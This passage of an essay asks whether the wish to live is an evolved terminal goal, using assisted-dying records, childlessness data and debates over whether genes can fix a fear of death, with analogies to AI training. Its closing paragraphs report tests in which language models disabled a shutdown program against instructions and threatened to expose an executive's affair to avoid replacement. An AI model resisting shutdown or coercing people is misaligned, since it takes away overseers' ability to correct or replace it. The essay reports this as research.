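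In another study, published in 2005, Chochinov and colleagues questioned 189 patients with end-stage cancer. Hopelessness, loss of dignity and the feeling of being a burden were more strongly associated with the will to live than physical symptoms were. These are also forms of distress, but they depend on what a person thinks of her life and her place among other people, and an animal could not learn them from burns and falls. Cochrane defines the will to live as the sum of all desires that require being alive. On that definition, we should expect it to fall when a patient can no longer hope for anything she wants.

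Many people want to live despite being very ill. Among 200 terminally ill patients whom Chochinov's team interviewed for a study published in 1995, nearly half had occasionally wished that death would come soon, but only 17 had a serious and lasting desire to die. Ten of the 17 were clinically depressed, compared with about 8 percent of the others. Two weeks later, the researchers were able to interview six of the 17 again, and the desire had weakened in four of them. Someone who cared only about reducing their future distress would have wanted to die in most of these patients' situations. Hope, pleasure, family, religious belief and a basic wish to live could each explain why most of the patients didn't.

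### Why people ask for an assisted death

Official records of assisted dying also include people's reasons for wanting to die. In Oregon, where patients must have an illness that doctors expect to be fatal within six months, doctors report each patient's concerns. According to the Oregon Health Authority, 367 people had an assisted death there in 2023. Of these, 92 percent were concerned about losing autonomy, 88 percent about being less able to do the things that made life enjoyable, and 64 percent about losing dignity. About a third were concerned about pain that they had or feared they would have.

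Pain came up more often in Canada. Doctors and nurses recorded poorly controlled pain, or worry about it, in 59 percent of assisted deaths there in 2022, but they recorded the loss of meaningful activities in 86 percent. In both places a patient can have several concerns, and the figures don't show which of them led to the decision. Patients may also find it easier to tell a doctor that they want to keep control of their lives than that they are frightened.

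If people want to live for the sake of other things, they should stop wanting to live when those things become impossible, so we would expect them to give the loss of enjoyable activities as their reason. Concern about autonomy would make sense if people had a drive for empowerment. A distress theorist can reply that losing one's independence and hobbies is miserable, and that people want to escape the misery. The records can't separate these explanations, because someone who can no longer garden has lost her reason to look forward to spring and is also unhappy about it.

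Separate fears of particular dangers, such as snakes or cliffs, explain little here, since a patient calmly signing a form isn't facing any of them. All these patients could have a basic wish to survive and still choose to die because they want something else more, and a person with a few weeks left gives up much less life than a healthy one. Patients who make this choice are also unusual, accounting for fewer than one in a hundred deaths in Oregon, and most people with the same illnesses never ask.

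In 2023, Oregon doctors prescribed lethal medication to 560 terminally ill people who had requested it. At least 82 of them never took it and later died of other causes. Some may have become too ill to take it, and some may have felt calmer knowing they could end their lives. Others may have decided they wanted the time they had left.

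## Why people give up having children more readily than they give up life

Many people choose never to have children, but very few choose to die. Someone who believes that staying alive is a basic human goal could turn this difference into an argument:

1. Natural selection rewards reproduction at least as strongly as survival.
2. Many people willingly have no children.
3. So having children is not a terminal goal for them, however strongly selection favoured it.
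4. Few people give up life as lightly.
5. So avoiding death is a terminal goal.

The first step is biologically sound because, as Buss pointed out, natural selection favors survival only to the extent that it helps reproduction. The second step depends on which people without children you count.

### Who goes without children

The American fertility rate fell to a record low in 2025, nearly 23 percent below its 2007 level, according to KSL's *US fertility rates drop to record low in 2025 as births fall* (2026). A falling rate can mean that more people have no children or that parents have smaller families, and only the first supports the claim that people readily give up having children. Some parents are choosing smaller families. For example, Sarah Harris, interviewed in NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026), had a daughter at 36 and decided, partly because of the cost, that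 one child was enough.

Ermisch (2026), in *The role of childlessness in changes in cohort fertility*, compares women born in 1960 and 1979 in sixteen countries to separate the effect of rising childlessness from that of smaller families. Suppose 90 percent of an older generation become mothers and have 2 children each on average, or 1.8 per woman. In a younger generation, 80 percent become mothers and have 1.8 each, or 1.44 per woman. The method multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other across the two generations. It therefore attributes 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19 of the 0.36 fall to childlessness and 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17 to smaller families. Ermisch found that rising childlessness explained much of the decline in Japan, South Korea, Spain and Poland, but little of it in some other countries.

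His figures cover women up to age 45, and few women have a first child after that. Figures for younger women are harder to interpret. In 2024, 52 percent of American women aged 20 to 39 had never given birth, according to HealthDay's *5.7 Million More U.S. Women Than Expected Were Childless in 2024* (2025). Many of them will still have children, and births to American women in their thirties and early forties are rising.

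The figures for childlessness also don't show who wanted children. A Michigan State University study found that the share of American nonparents who want no children rose from 14 percent in 2002 to 29 percent in 2023, according to Secret Life of Mom, a parenting website. Bradley, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *What's Behind Declining Birth Rates in the U.S.?*, compared women of different generations at the same age and found a large drop in the desire for children, but only in Gen Z, the youngest generation. They list explanations including better jobs for women, rising costs, changing priorities and fear of dying in childbirth. Young progressives also mention climate change, according to The New York Sun's *For More Than Half of Gen Z*.

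Other people want children but don't have what they think they need first. Fortune (2026) reports that the economist Claudia Goldin argues women are waiting for men who show in advance that they will be dependable fathers. Fewer women are marrying by the usual age for starting a family. The Institute for Family Studies' *Fertility decline is broad based across education levels* reports that among American women with college degrees, the share who had never married by 35 rose from 19.2 percent of those born in the late 1970s to 24.5 percent of those born in the late 1980s. The rise was similar among women without degrees.

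A third group cannot have children for medical reasons, and Bradley and colleagues found that such difficulties have become more common.

People's reasons for not having children seem to vary with age. In a survey the Pew Research Center published in 2024, 57 percent of childless Americans under 50 who thought they were unlikely to have children said a major reason was simply not wanting them. Among childless people aged 50 and over, 31 percent gave that reason and 39 percent said it just didn't happen. The older group may have wanted children more, or some of the younger group may change their minds.

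The second step is true of only a minority of people. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, cites a 2022 study in which 22 percent of the people polled neither had children nor wanted any.

### Sex, tenderness and contraception

Not everyone wants as many descendants as possible, even though selection favours those who leave the most. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky argues that this is because brains learned from rewards long before any could plan far ahead. An animal cannot work out that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter and breed in spring, but it will look for more fat if fat tastes good. Selection therefore favoured brains that found things like food, sex and the company of their young rewarding, because those things usually led to more descendants.

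Once humans could plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. Replacing these rewards with the single aim of spreading one's genes would have required a complete redesign, but natural selection works by small changes to what already exists. It would also have required the brain to represent an idea that biologists formulated only in the twentieth century.

Yudkowsky also describes a person with that single aim. She would have sex only to conceive and eat only to stay fit for reproduction. In old age she would look after her grandchildren, and she would stop wanting to live once she used more of the family's resources than she contributed. Old people generally don't feel this way, so the wish to live is not just a means to spreading genes.

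For most of human history, people who wanted sex and became attached to babies usually had descendants without aiming to. Contraception lets a couple fully satisfy their desire for sex without conceiving. There is then no baby to arouse their tenderness, so neither impulse makes them feel they have missed anything.

This explanation weakens the argument for a survival goal. If selection could ensure reproduction through lust and tenderness, without giving people the aim of reproducing, it could have ensured survival in the same way, through hunger, pain and fear.

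A defender of the survival goal can argue that before reliable contraception, people who wanted sex would have babies whether they wanted them or not, so a separate wish for babies would have done little to increase births. A wish to stay alive could have made more difference, because it would lead people who could plan to avoid dangers they didn't instinctively fear. But this only shows that a survival goal would have been useful, and many useful traits have never evolved.

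### Wanting children, but wanting something else more

People who willingly have no children may still want them for their own sake, contrary to the third step, because a terminal goal can lose to another goal. A woman may long for a child and still decide against having one because she also wants to be a surgeon. Any regret she felt would be a sign that she had wanted a child.

Sotala thinks the desire for sex was never enough to sustain the human species. A baby needs years of care, and even without contraception, parents could limit their families by neglecting or killing infants. According to an anthropology book he quotes, the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, did this to about a fifth of their children, because parents constantly on the move could not carry and guard them all. He concludes that humans have separate desires to have sex, have children and care for them, and have always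 weighed these against other desires. Farming families wanted more children than foraging families, because a farmer's children could soon start working.

He thinks modern couples who stay childless have the desires evolution gave them, but that other desires outweigh these in their circumstances. This makes the third step doubtful for many of the people it is about. The step is also hard to test, because someone who has never wanted a child usually behaves like someone who wants one very weakly.

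Still, some people do seem to have wanted children mainly as a means to something else. "Historically, people had children because they needed them," the economist Myra Strober told Fortune, referring to the work children did on farms. The number of children people intend to have has recently fallen, and *Falling Fertility* (Fernández, Berniell and Onofri, 2026) found that the largest contributor was that fewer people think they need children for a fulfilled life. Someone who wanted a child in order to be fulfilled would lose that reason if they came to think they could be fulfilled without one.

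Others would accept no substitute for a real child. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* points out that many couples deliberately stop using contraception and some go through fertility treatment. A reader of an essay by the blogger dynomight observes that people happily accept a pill that allows sex without pregnancy, but would be disturbed by a pill that gave them the joys of parenthood without a child. Someone who wanted only the feelings should welcome the second pill too.

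Even these people do not usually want to spread their genes. A commenter on *The curious case* notes that a man could have hundreds of biological children by donating sperm, at little cost beyond travel, yet almost no men try. Men who want to be fathers turn this down because they want to bring up a child, which sperm donors usually don't do.

### What a person loses by dying and by having no children

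The argument fails at its last step because giving up children and giving up life are not comparable sacrifices. A person without children can still do nearly everything else she wants, and may have more time for it, whereas death would prevent her from doing any of it. Someone who valued survival only as a means to other goals would therefore give up children much more readily than life.

Suppose a woman values her work at 30, her friendships at 30, travel at 20 and raising a child at 20, but places no value on being alive as such. A child would take up so much of her time that her work would be worth only 15 to her and travel only 5. She decides against having a child because her life would be worth 20 + 15 + 30 + 5 = 70 with one and 80 without, but she would lose all 80 if she died.

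An observer would see her give up having a child for a gain of 10 but refuse almost any gain in exchange for her life. He might conclude that survival was her most basic goal, although it isn't on her list. She would make the same two choices if we added being alive to the list with a value of 50.

People can also postpone having a child, unlike staying alive. A woman who doesn't want a child at 28 may keep putting it off until she is 45 without ever deciding against it. And dying brings pain, fear and grief, whereas a child who is never conceived doesn't suffer.

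It would be fairer to compare giving up having children with giving up *part* of one's life. Smokers who never quit lose about ten years on average, and most of them know that smoking is dangerous. Like the patients who stop taking their cholesterol tablets, they give up years of life for fairly small pleasures and conveniences, at least when those years are far away and the loss is uncertain. Addiction and wishful thinking explain some of this, but the fourth step seems weaker once we count people who shorten their lives as well as those who end them.

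The comparison is also fairer if we imagine that someone else would carry on everything the dead person cared about. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as widely as possible. Most people would find the offer abhorrent, which confirms that they don't live for their genes. But the paper's writer would eagerly accept a replacement that pursued what he would want if he knew more and thought more clearly. If he means it, he seems to value his survival mainly for what it achieves. But he would also expect the replacement to bring him back to life soon, so he may not think he would be giving up much.

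### Predators and persuasive ideas

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that the fear of death might be more robust than any desire to reproduce because predators tried to kill our ancestors, while no animal did everything it could to trick them out of having children. Predators exploit any gap in their prey's defences, so selection would have closed those gaps. Kwa was interested in whether training an AI system against opponents would make its goals similarly hard to dislodge.

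Our ancestors certainly had predators. Early human relatives lived at the edge of the savanna among large carnivores that were roughly ten times as abundant as they are today, according to Nautilus' *When We Were Lunch*, and some of these relatives' fossils seem to bear tooth marks. Kanagawa and Doya (2025) note in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* that many researchers believe fear evolved for escaping predators.

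The second half of the claim is weaker. Men competed for partners, and a man who drove a rival away from a woman was trying to stop him from having children with her. But such opposition would favour lust, jealousy and persistence, which help to win and keep a partner, and not necessarily a wish for children. Predation could likewise have favoured sharper eyesight and quicker fear without favouring a general wish to live. Kwa's explanation therefore plausibly accounts only for why people are so good at avoiding attack.

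Another participant in the discussion replied that our ancestors did encounter ideas that worked against reproduction. A religion that praises celibacy, for example, can spread from person to person even though its most devoted followers have no children. The participant added that ideas can also weaken the fear of death. On some interpretations of quantum physics, many copies of each person exist and at least one always survives, and this thought had made the participant much less afraid.

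The response was to ask whether the participant had become less likely to jump out of the way of a car or get screened for heart disease. This is a good question because someone can stop dreading death and still have all the habits that help them avoid it.

Soldiers and martyrs are better evidence, because they act on their beliefs. Some warrior cultures have taught young men to seek death in battle, and some of those men did. Such teaching can lead men to accept death for honour or a place in heaven, but a man who expects heaven may not think he is giving up life.

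Social influence also seems to affect how many children people want. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) reports that young Americans with very helpful friends want nearly one more child than those with unsupportive friends. The friends may not be the cause, since people who want large families may choose friends who will help raise them. If ideas do affect the wish for children more than the wish to live, the reason could again be that people who decide against children can still pursue their other plans.

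### Whether evolution failed

Writers who compare evolution with the training of AI systems often treat falling birth rates as a failure for evolution. They argue that selection favoured reproduction for millions of years, yet people abandoned it as soon as they had the means. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, dynomight recommends judging evolution by more specific goals that people pursued in ancestral conditions and that were closely tied to reproduction, such as not starving. Choosing the goals after seeing what people do would be cheating, because even modern people's attachment to short videos could then count as a success for evolution.

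He scores how strongly modern people still pursue seven such goals, using numbers he admits he made up. He gives self-protection 9 out of 10 and parenting 7. He thinks 7 is fair because birth rates are falling, but many people still freeze their eggs, adopt at great expense or go through difficult treatment to have a child.

The scores for self-protection and parenting are closer than the argument from childlessness suggests. If they are roughly right, most people still have both motives, but the parenting motive has become somewhat weaker relative to others. However, dynomight defines self-protection as avoiding violence and accidents, and separate fears could lead people to do that without a general drive to avoid death.

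In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell denies that evolution failed. He argues that it should be judged by how many copies of human genes exist, and that humans have done more than ten thousand times better than a typical species of great ape. He adds that if intelligence tended to make a species lose interest in breeding, we might have found the ruins of earlier civilisations that died out for that reason.

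A commenter objects that selection favours genes that become more common *relative* to their rivals, even if the population shrinks. For example, in a group of 100 animals that reproduce by copying themselves, half might carry a gene that helps its carriers but harms the whole group, so that carriers leave an average of 0.9 offspring each and the rest leave 0.8. The next generation has 45 carriers and 40 others, so the gene's share has risen from 50 to 53 percent while the population has shrunk to 85. A large population therefore doesn't show that its members are doing what selection favours. People who choose to have fewer children than they could are letting other people's genes become more common.

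The commenter is right about how selection usually works, but we can't infer what people want from either measure. Eight billion people could exist because their ancestors wanted large families, or because their ancestors wanted sex and loved the babies that followed.

### Parents who risk their lives for their children

Some people who would give up almost anything to stay alive would give up their lives for a child. In 1989, Teri Smith gave part of her liver to her baby daughter Alyssa in Chicago, in the first successful living-donor liver transplant in the United States. Surgeons had little experience of the operation, and it had no medical benefit for Smith herself. In their 2011 paper "Drowning for love", Richard Franklin and John Pearn described people in Australia who drowned while trying to rescue a child.

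Most rescuers probably expect to survive, and someone who jumps into a river has little time to think. Gianna Beretta Molla, an Italian doctor, had months to think. She developed a tumour of the womb during pregnancy in 1961. The safest operation for her would have ended the pregnancy, so she refused it. She told her doctors to save the baby if they had to choose, and she died a week after her daughter was born. She was a devout Catholic, so her faith may have influenced her as much as her love for the child.

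Nobody seems to have counted how many parents would make such a choice, and saying that you would die for your child is much easier than doing it. Not all parents put their children first, as the Ache parents show, and we shouldn't expect selection to favour parents who always do. A mother of 25 who dies to save one child loses the four she might have had later, and her other young children may not survive without her. A mother of 45 has fewer descendants to lose. Selection can still favour large sacrifices for offspring. Discover gives the example of a mother's body turning nutrients from her own blood into milk.

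Parents like Molla are a problem for the third step. If giving something up showed that it was never a terminal goal, her death would show that survival was never one for her. It is more sensible to conclude that her daughter mattered more to her than survival did. Likewise, a couple who decide against children may have wanted them for their own sake while wanting something else more.

A woman can be content at 25 never to have children and ready at 35 to die for her daughter. In the meantime she has become attached to a particular child, and this attachment now outranks her own survival. Evolution may have prepared her to form it, but she could not have had it before her daughter existed. A goal can therefore come to outrank survival without being present from the start. A soldier's devotion to his regiment, which no gene could specify, can do so as well. Most people would give up having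 children before they gave up life, but they could have that preference whether evolution gave them a wish to live, they learned one from pain and grief, or they have a great deal to live for.

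## How genes could fix a goal about death

If evolution gave people the goal of staying alive, genes must somehow make a brain dislike death before it knows what death is. A baby has no concept of death. When she acquires one a few years later, her genes must have a way to connect it to something that already motivates her, such as fear.

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes can't make this connection directly. If he is right, the fear of death must develop indirectly, probably in a way that involves learning.

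### Why genes can't find the concept

Turner thinks that the fine wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, probably starts out more or less random and that experience fills it with concepts. If so, the cells that come to represent death in a girl's brain will differ from those in her brother's. To make both children fear death directly, their genes would have to build a circuit that switches on when a child thinks about death and not otherwise. That circuit would need to connect to the right cells, and genes can't specify in advance which cells those will be.

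He compares this with a problem in AI. Suppose designers want an AI to value trees. Training will probably give it a concept of a tree, but the designers can't write a program beforehand that will find this concept inside the trained network and count the trees the AI believes exist.

Genes can build responses to signals that arrive at a predictable place. The cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain are in much the same position in everyone, so Turner readily accepts that genes build a detector for cute faces and connect it to reward. The chick's response to an expanding disk fits this pattern, and so does the panic that carbon dioxide causes, which begins with receptors inside the body. But he doubts that genes can build a circuit that detects when you are thinking about your family or about cheating on your partner, or when you believe someone has higher status than you.

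He denies only that genes can single out the thought of death and attach something to it. He accepts that genes help build the whole adult brain, including its concept of death, just as programmers indirectly produce everything in a trained network.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work on the brain influenced Turner, made a similar point in a comment on *The heritability of human values*. He thinks most people may store the concept of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even within a millimetre of the same spot, but not in the same cells. He adds that some cultures might have two concepts of death. He doesn't believe that genes make humans afraid of death, but he leaves open that they could do so indirectly, with the help of learning.

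Recordings from single brain cells support the claim about location. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported that a cell in one epilepsy patient responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to hardly anything else. Genes could not have specified in advance which cell would respond to her.

Turner also considers whether concepts might at least form in reliable positions relative to one another. He replies that people born blind develop very different functional areas in the brain, so a circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone. But Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found in 2020 that when people born blind felt 3D-printed faces, they used roughly the same patch of cortex that sighted people use to see faces. The brain's large-scale layout therefore depends less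 on experience than Turner assumed, which makes his reply look weaker. Still, such a patch contains millions of cells, and death, unlike a face, has no shape to see or touch.

### Three possibilities and some odds

Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true: genes solved the problem in a way that AI designers could copy, they solved it in a way that designers can't copy, or they didn't solve it, and people acquire most of what they care about from fairly simple inborn circuitry and a great deal of learning. He thinks genes didn't solve it. In his view, designers would learn a lot from either a solution they could copy or the discovery that humans manage without one.

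He put the chance that evolution had built a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people at less than 4 percent. After talking to Richard Ngo, he gave about an 8 percent chance that genes can reach several interesting mental events of this kind. In August 2022 he lowered this to 3 percent, partly because of an argument from the 1950s about why chicks peck. The biologist Konrad Lorenz considered pecking innate, but Daniel Lehrman replied that earlier research had traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg, and that calling a behaviour innate does not explain how it develops.

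Lehrman's warning is sensible, but it is a weak reason to go from 8 percent to 3. A chick that moves its head inside the egg isn't acquiring a concept, so the example is little evidence about whether genes can access one. Turner reached his figures by judgement, not calculation.

### Picking out death by its clues

One commenter on Turner's essay thinks genes could pick out a concept using examples. For example, they could store ten pictures of trees in some compressed form. Once a child had learned about trees, a built-in process could run through the pictures, identify the cells that responded most strongly, and connect those cells to reward. The genes would not have to encode where the cells are or exactly what a tree is.

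The commenter admits that the pictures are a crude illustration but thinks death would be easy to pick out this way. Death follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. Each clue also fits other things. For example, a sleeping child can't do anything either, but she usually wasn't in agony beforehand, and she wakes up. A concept that fits all the clues well is very likely to be death.

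These clues would work even though cultures disagree about death. The commenter points out that even people who believe in ghosts accept that ordinary tasks are much harder for the dead than for the living. The proposal would also explain why very small children endanger themselves without apparent fear, since they haven't yet formed the concept of death that the fear is supposed to attach to.

Turner objects that most of these clues are learned concepts. Before genes could use "serious illness" or "unable to do anything" to locate the concept of death, they would have to locate those concepts in the cortex, which is the same problem. He agrees that some complicated arrangement of genes might work in principle, but compares the proposal to ideas for controlling AI that seem plausible until someone tries them.

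Another participant argued that children often have to learn from adults that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. If genes attached fear to the concept of death, children should become averse to death soon after they grasp the concept. Slaughter and Griffiths found that children with a more mature understanding of death were less afraid of it, which supports this objection, although an inborn fear could also take years to develop. The participant added that people can hate a prospect that evolution never prepared them for. For example, he said he would be strongly averse to having his arm turned into a balloon animal because he can see what he would lose.

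The commenter conceded that the fear of death might come from other fears and motives, but thought some of those could be abstract enough to need the same kind of mechanism.

Turner's objection applies to clues that require understanding, but some clues don't. Pain and breathlessness begin with signals from the body, and hearing other people scream begins with signals from the ear. Genes can make the brain respond to all of these signals, but that still doesn't explain how the brain links them to the concept of death.

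### Alarms older than the cortex

In a critical review under Turner's essay, Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, pointed out that evolution had built elaborate control systems long before animals had a cortex. Even organisms without a nervous system find food, avoid harm and reproduce. When the cortex evolved, he argued, evolution didn't have to give it goals from scratch, because it could connect the cortex to these older systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state.

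On Kulveit's account, the cortex learns concepts partly to predict what the body is about to do. The sight of a lion leads older parts of the brain to release chemicals that prepare the body to run. The cortex senses the result and learns to expect it the next time. Because the cortex learns the fear along with the concept, no other process has to search it for dangerous ideas and attach fear to them. As evidence, Kulveit invites readers to think about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon and notice how their own body responds.

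Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older systems. But he asked whether anyone knows that genes can reach abstract concepts through them, and said he knew of no evidence that would justify confidence that they can.

Kulveit's account explains well how a learned idea could become frightening, but explains less well why the idea of *death* would. On this account, any idea that regularly predicts an alarm will become frightening, including the idea of a dentist's drill. Genes would specify the alarm, and experience would determine what people come to fear. Kulveit says it is unclear whether this counts as genes fixing a goal directly or indirectly.

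### Hands, immune systems and spiders' eyes

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who wrote *The heritability of human values*, thinks Turner's argument proves too much. Thousands of genes interact to build something as simple as a finger, and scientists can't follow the whole process, but nobody concludes that genes can't build hands or immune systems. He argues that if we find it hard to imagine how genes could code for an abstract fear of death, that may show only the limits of our imagination.

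Unlike a concept, a hand grows in the same place on everyone, so it doesn't fully answer Turner's argument. The immune system is a better example. It has to recognise viruses that no ancestor met, so genes can't list its targets and instead supply a procedure for finding them. The body makes an enormous variety of immune cells, each recognising something different. As these cells mature, the thymus, an organ in the chest, exposes many of them to samples of the body's own proteins, and most of the cells that react strongly die. Later, cells that recognise an invader multiply.

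This closely resembles picking out a concept by example, and it shows that genes can direct a system towards something they don't describe. But the thymus can produce the samples because genes contain the recipes for the body's own proteins, and they contain no comparable recipe for the experience of thinking about death.

Miller also gives the example of jumping spiders, whose extra eyes let them detect predators approaching from behind. He says these eyes functionally encode a fear of death in the spider's body. He would say the same of any adaptation against starvation, infection or attack.

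Turner didn't dispute that evolution shapes animals to avoid death in this sense. He denied that genes can build a circuit that fires if and only if a person is thinking about death. The spider's eyes don't need such a circuit because they respond to something moving behind the spider, which is the kind of signal genes can build a circuit to detect. The example therefore supports the view that evolution produced many separate defences, but it provides little evidence about whether people have a general goal of staying alive.

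Miller replied that animals reliably keep track of predators, mates, offspring and other things that matter for reproduction, which suggests that the details of brain development don't constrain evolution much. Turner responded by asking whether we would notice if selection couldn't act directly on something as abstract as a fear of death.

He illustrated the point with an invented case. Adult frogs learn that a certain undercurrent is deadly, but nothing they can see or feel distinguishes it. Evolution might be unable to make frogs fear that undercurrent, even if it drowned many of them. A biologist who studied the frogs would see good eyes, quick legs and a dozen well-adapted fears, and would have no reason to note that this one was missing.

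Turner is right that we tend to notice the adaptations that exist and not those that are missing. His question also weakens any argument that infers an inborn fear of death from evolution's general success. But it doesn't show that selection failed in this case. By the end, the two men thought they agreed on most points. Miller was asking what selection would favor, and Turner was asking how development could produce it.

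### From an inborn alarm to the dread of death

The replies to Turner suggest how genes could make people dread death without locating the concept of death. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, and a steering subsystem, which follows relatively fixed rules and controls what the learning subsystem learns from. Evolution thus built a source of training signals into the brain itself. *Inner alignment in the brain* similarly describes the cortex as trained by signals from older structures below it.

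Imagine a girl whose grandmother dies. At the funeral her parents cry, which sets off an inborn alarm in her with a strength of 8. Many groups of cells in her cortex are active at the time, including one that has begun to represent death and another that represents lilies. Suppose each group's link to the alarm follows the same learning formula as the child's fear of the stove, again with a learning rate of 0.5. Both links go from 0 to 4, and after a second funeral they reach 6. Over the next few weeks the girl sees lilies on the kitchen table three times. Nothing upsets her, so the alarm is 0, and the lily link falls to 3, then 1.5, then 0.75. She rarely thinks about death at such calm moments, so the death link stays near 6.

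Her genes supplied the alarm and the rule for changing the links. The same rule would connect the right cells in her brother's brain, wherever they were, so the genes didn't have to specify which cells would represent death. When she later understands that she will die herself, the thought activates the same cells in her brain and sets off some of the alarm.

The evidence for inborn alarms is good, at least in mice. Dominic Evans and colleagues (2018) recorded from the midbrains of mice while a dark disk expanded overhead. Cells in one region became more active as the threat grew, and when their signals were strong enough to activate a second region, the mouse ran for shelter. Experience can change this inborn alarm. Sara Mederos and colleagues reported in 2025 that mice can learn to ignore such a disk once it has proved harmless. The mice needed part of their visual cortex to learn this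 but not to remember it, because the memory formed in an older structure deeper in the brain.

There is also good evidence that the brain learns to predict alarms. Quigley, Kanoski and colleagues (2021), in *Functions of Interoception*, describe how the nervous system anticipates signals from the body as well as sensing them. Barrett and Simmons (2015) go further, proposing that the brain constantly predicts incoming signals and tries to reduce its errors. Their theory of how the whole cortex works is influential, but the girl's case requires only that her brain can learn what usually comes before an alarm.

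The alarm must also respond to a mere thought. In 2001 Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues told volunteers that they might receive a shock when they saw a square of a certain colour. None of them ever did, but when the square appeared, their skin showed signs of arousal and the amygdala became more active. Marianne Reddan and colleagues (2018) taught people to fear a sound by pairing it with a shock. Once the shocks stopped, those who only imagined the sound lost about as much of their fear as those who heard it again. So words and imagination can both change what sets off an alarm. But the volunteers knew what pain was, so these experiments can't show that people would fear a painless event in the same way.

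The link between death and oneself has the weakest support. Yair Dor-Ziderman and colleagues (2019) showed people a series of similar faces followed by a different one, which normally produces a brief signal of surprise in the brain. When the faces were the person's own and appeared with words about death, the signal disappeared. The researchers think the brain resists connecting death with the self and treats it as something that happens to other people. In 2025 the same team reported that experienced meditators' responses suggested they accepted the connection.

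Neither experiment shows where the aversion to death comes from, and each depends on interpreting a small change in brain activity. Nobody has tracked what happens in children's brains from their first experiences of death until they dread it as adults.

The rule for changing the links also leads to a prediction that may be wrong. If calm exposure weakens fear, people who often think calmly about death should come to fear it less, as the girl came to feel nothing about lilies. Tibetan monks train themselves to reflect on death, yet Nichols and colleagues found that they feared it more than the other groups did. Perhaps their reflections aren't calm, or perhaps the fear of death doesn't fade as a fear of lilies would.

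Even if the girl comes to dread death, she doesn't yet have a goal of avoiding it, because she could respond by changing the subject whenever anyone mentions a funeral. But if her brain judges plans by imagining their results, a plan that ends in her death will set off the alarm, and she will tend to reject it. This could explain why the woman refuses the stranger's offer. When she imagines accepting, her brain gives the resulting death a bad value, whether or not she would feel anything. No experiment has tested whether people make real decisions about their lives this way.

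### Whether such a goal is installed or derived

The girl's aversion to death is derived in the sense that it wouldn't have formed without the alarm at her grandmother's funeral. It may still become a terminal goal if it outlasts her memory of the funeral.

The drive to avoid death could also be an installed goal. In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, Miller cites Leda Cosmides and John Tooby's argument that genes can leave out any information that children's surroundings reliably provide. Genes don't need to encode information about gravity, for instance, because every child drops things. Nearly every child in the past would also have seen dead animals, lost relatives and watched adults grieve. A goal that depends on these experiences could appear in almost everyone without any child working out that death is bad.

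An installed goal must develop reliably, and it must also exist *because* selection favoured it. Suppose some children linked the idea of death to alarm slightly more readily than others, took fewer fatal risks as a result, and left more descendants. Selection would then have favoured the dread of death itself, and the goal would be installed even though each child learned it. But if selection favoured quick learning of fear only because it protected children from fire and snakes, the dread of death would be a by-product. An adult could have the same feelings with either history, so asking people about their motives can't show which one is true.

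An experiment like Cook and Mineka's with snakes and flowers might help show whether selection prepared children to dread death. Some evidence for this would be children learning to dread death more easily than other losses that bring as much grief, such as a parent leaving for good. Researchers couldn't ethically frighten children to find out, but they could compare children who had already suffered different kinds of loss. The result would still be hard to interpret, because death differs from a parent's departure in so many ways.

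Twin studies can't settle the question either. Miller argues from them that genes influence people's values, and Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, guesses that genes account for about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. But mathematical ability is also partly heritable, and Turner doubts that people evolved specifically to do mathematics. Byrnes explains how genes could influence values indirectly. People with slightly different inborn rewards gradually drift toward different activities, friends and beliefs, so genetic differences can matter more as people get older. Similarly, a child with an unusually sensitive alarm might grow into an adult with an unusual dread of death, even though none of her genes relates specifically to death.

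The best evidence in this account is for the separate inborn alarms. The later steps are plausible, but they fit whether the drive to avoid death is a by-product or a goal that selection favoured.

### What AI researchers infer from the fear of death

Turner and Pope were interested in the fear of death because they wanted to know how training can give a learner particular goals. If humans reliably come to care about their families without genes being able to locate the concept of a family in the brain, AI designers might not need to locate an AI's concepts either. They could instead choose rewards and experiences that lead it to form the right goals. Pope expects designers to be able to use methods similar to evolution's.

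The commenter who proposed picking out concepts by example doubts that evolution's methods would still work on an AI much smarter than people, because its concepts might be very unlike ours. People treat a coin toss as chance, for example, but a system with enough computing power might track the coin's spin and the air currents instead. Miller worries that AI designers may not be able to tolerate many failures. Evolution arrived at its rewards by trial and error, and countless animals died because their brains rewarded the wrong things.

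Byrnes notes that designers also have advantages over parents. They can choose an AI's rewards as they like, whereas a mother can't directly trigger a reward in her son's brain when he has a kind thought.

Researchers also disagree about which part of human history resembles AI training. Some compare training with evolution and take people's use of contraception as a warning that an AI may not want what its training rewarded. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, considers evolution a bad analogy for AI training. The animals of one generation go through billions of learning steps, but what they learned disappears when they die, and selection only slightly changes the balance of traits in the next generation. AI training directly changes the network that does the learning and keeps the results, so it is more like the learning that happens during one person's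 life.

Pope's comparison seems to fit most AI training better, but it isn't entirely reassuring. If a girl can acquire a lasting aversion to death from alarms about other things, an AI could also acquire an unintended aversion to being switched off.

In some tests, language models appear averse to being shut down or replaced. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that a program would shut down their computer before they finished. Several models sometimes disabled the program, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. They did so more often when told they would never run again. In the same year Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many of them threatened to reveal the affair unless he changed his mind.

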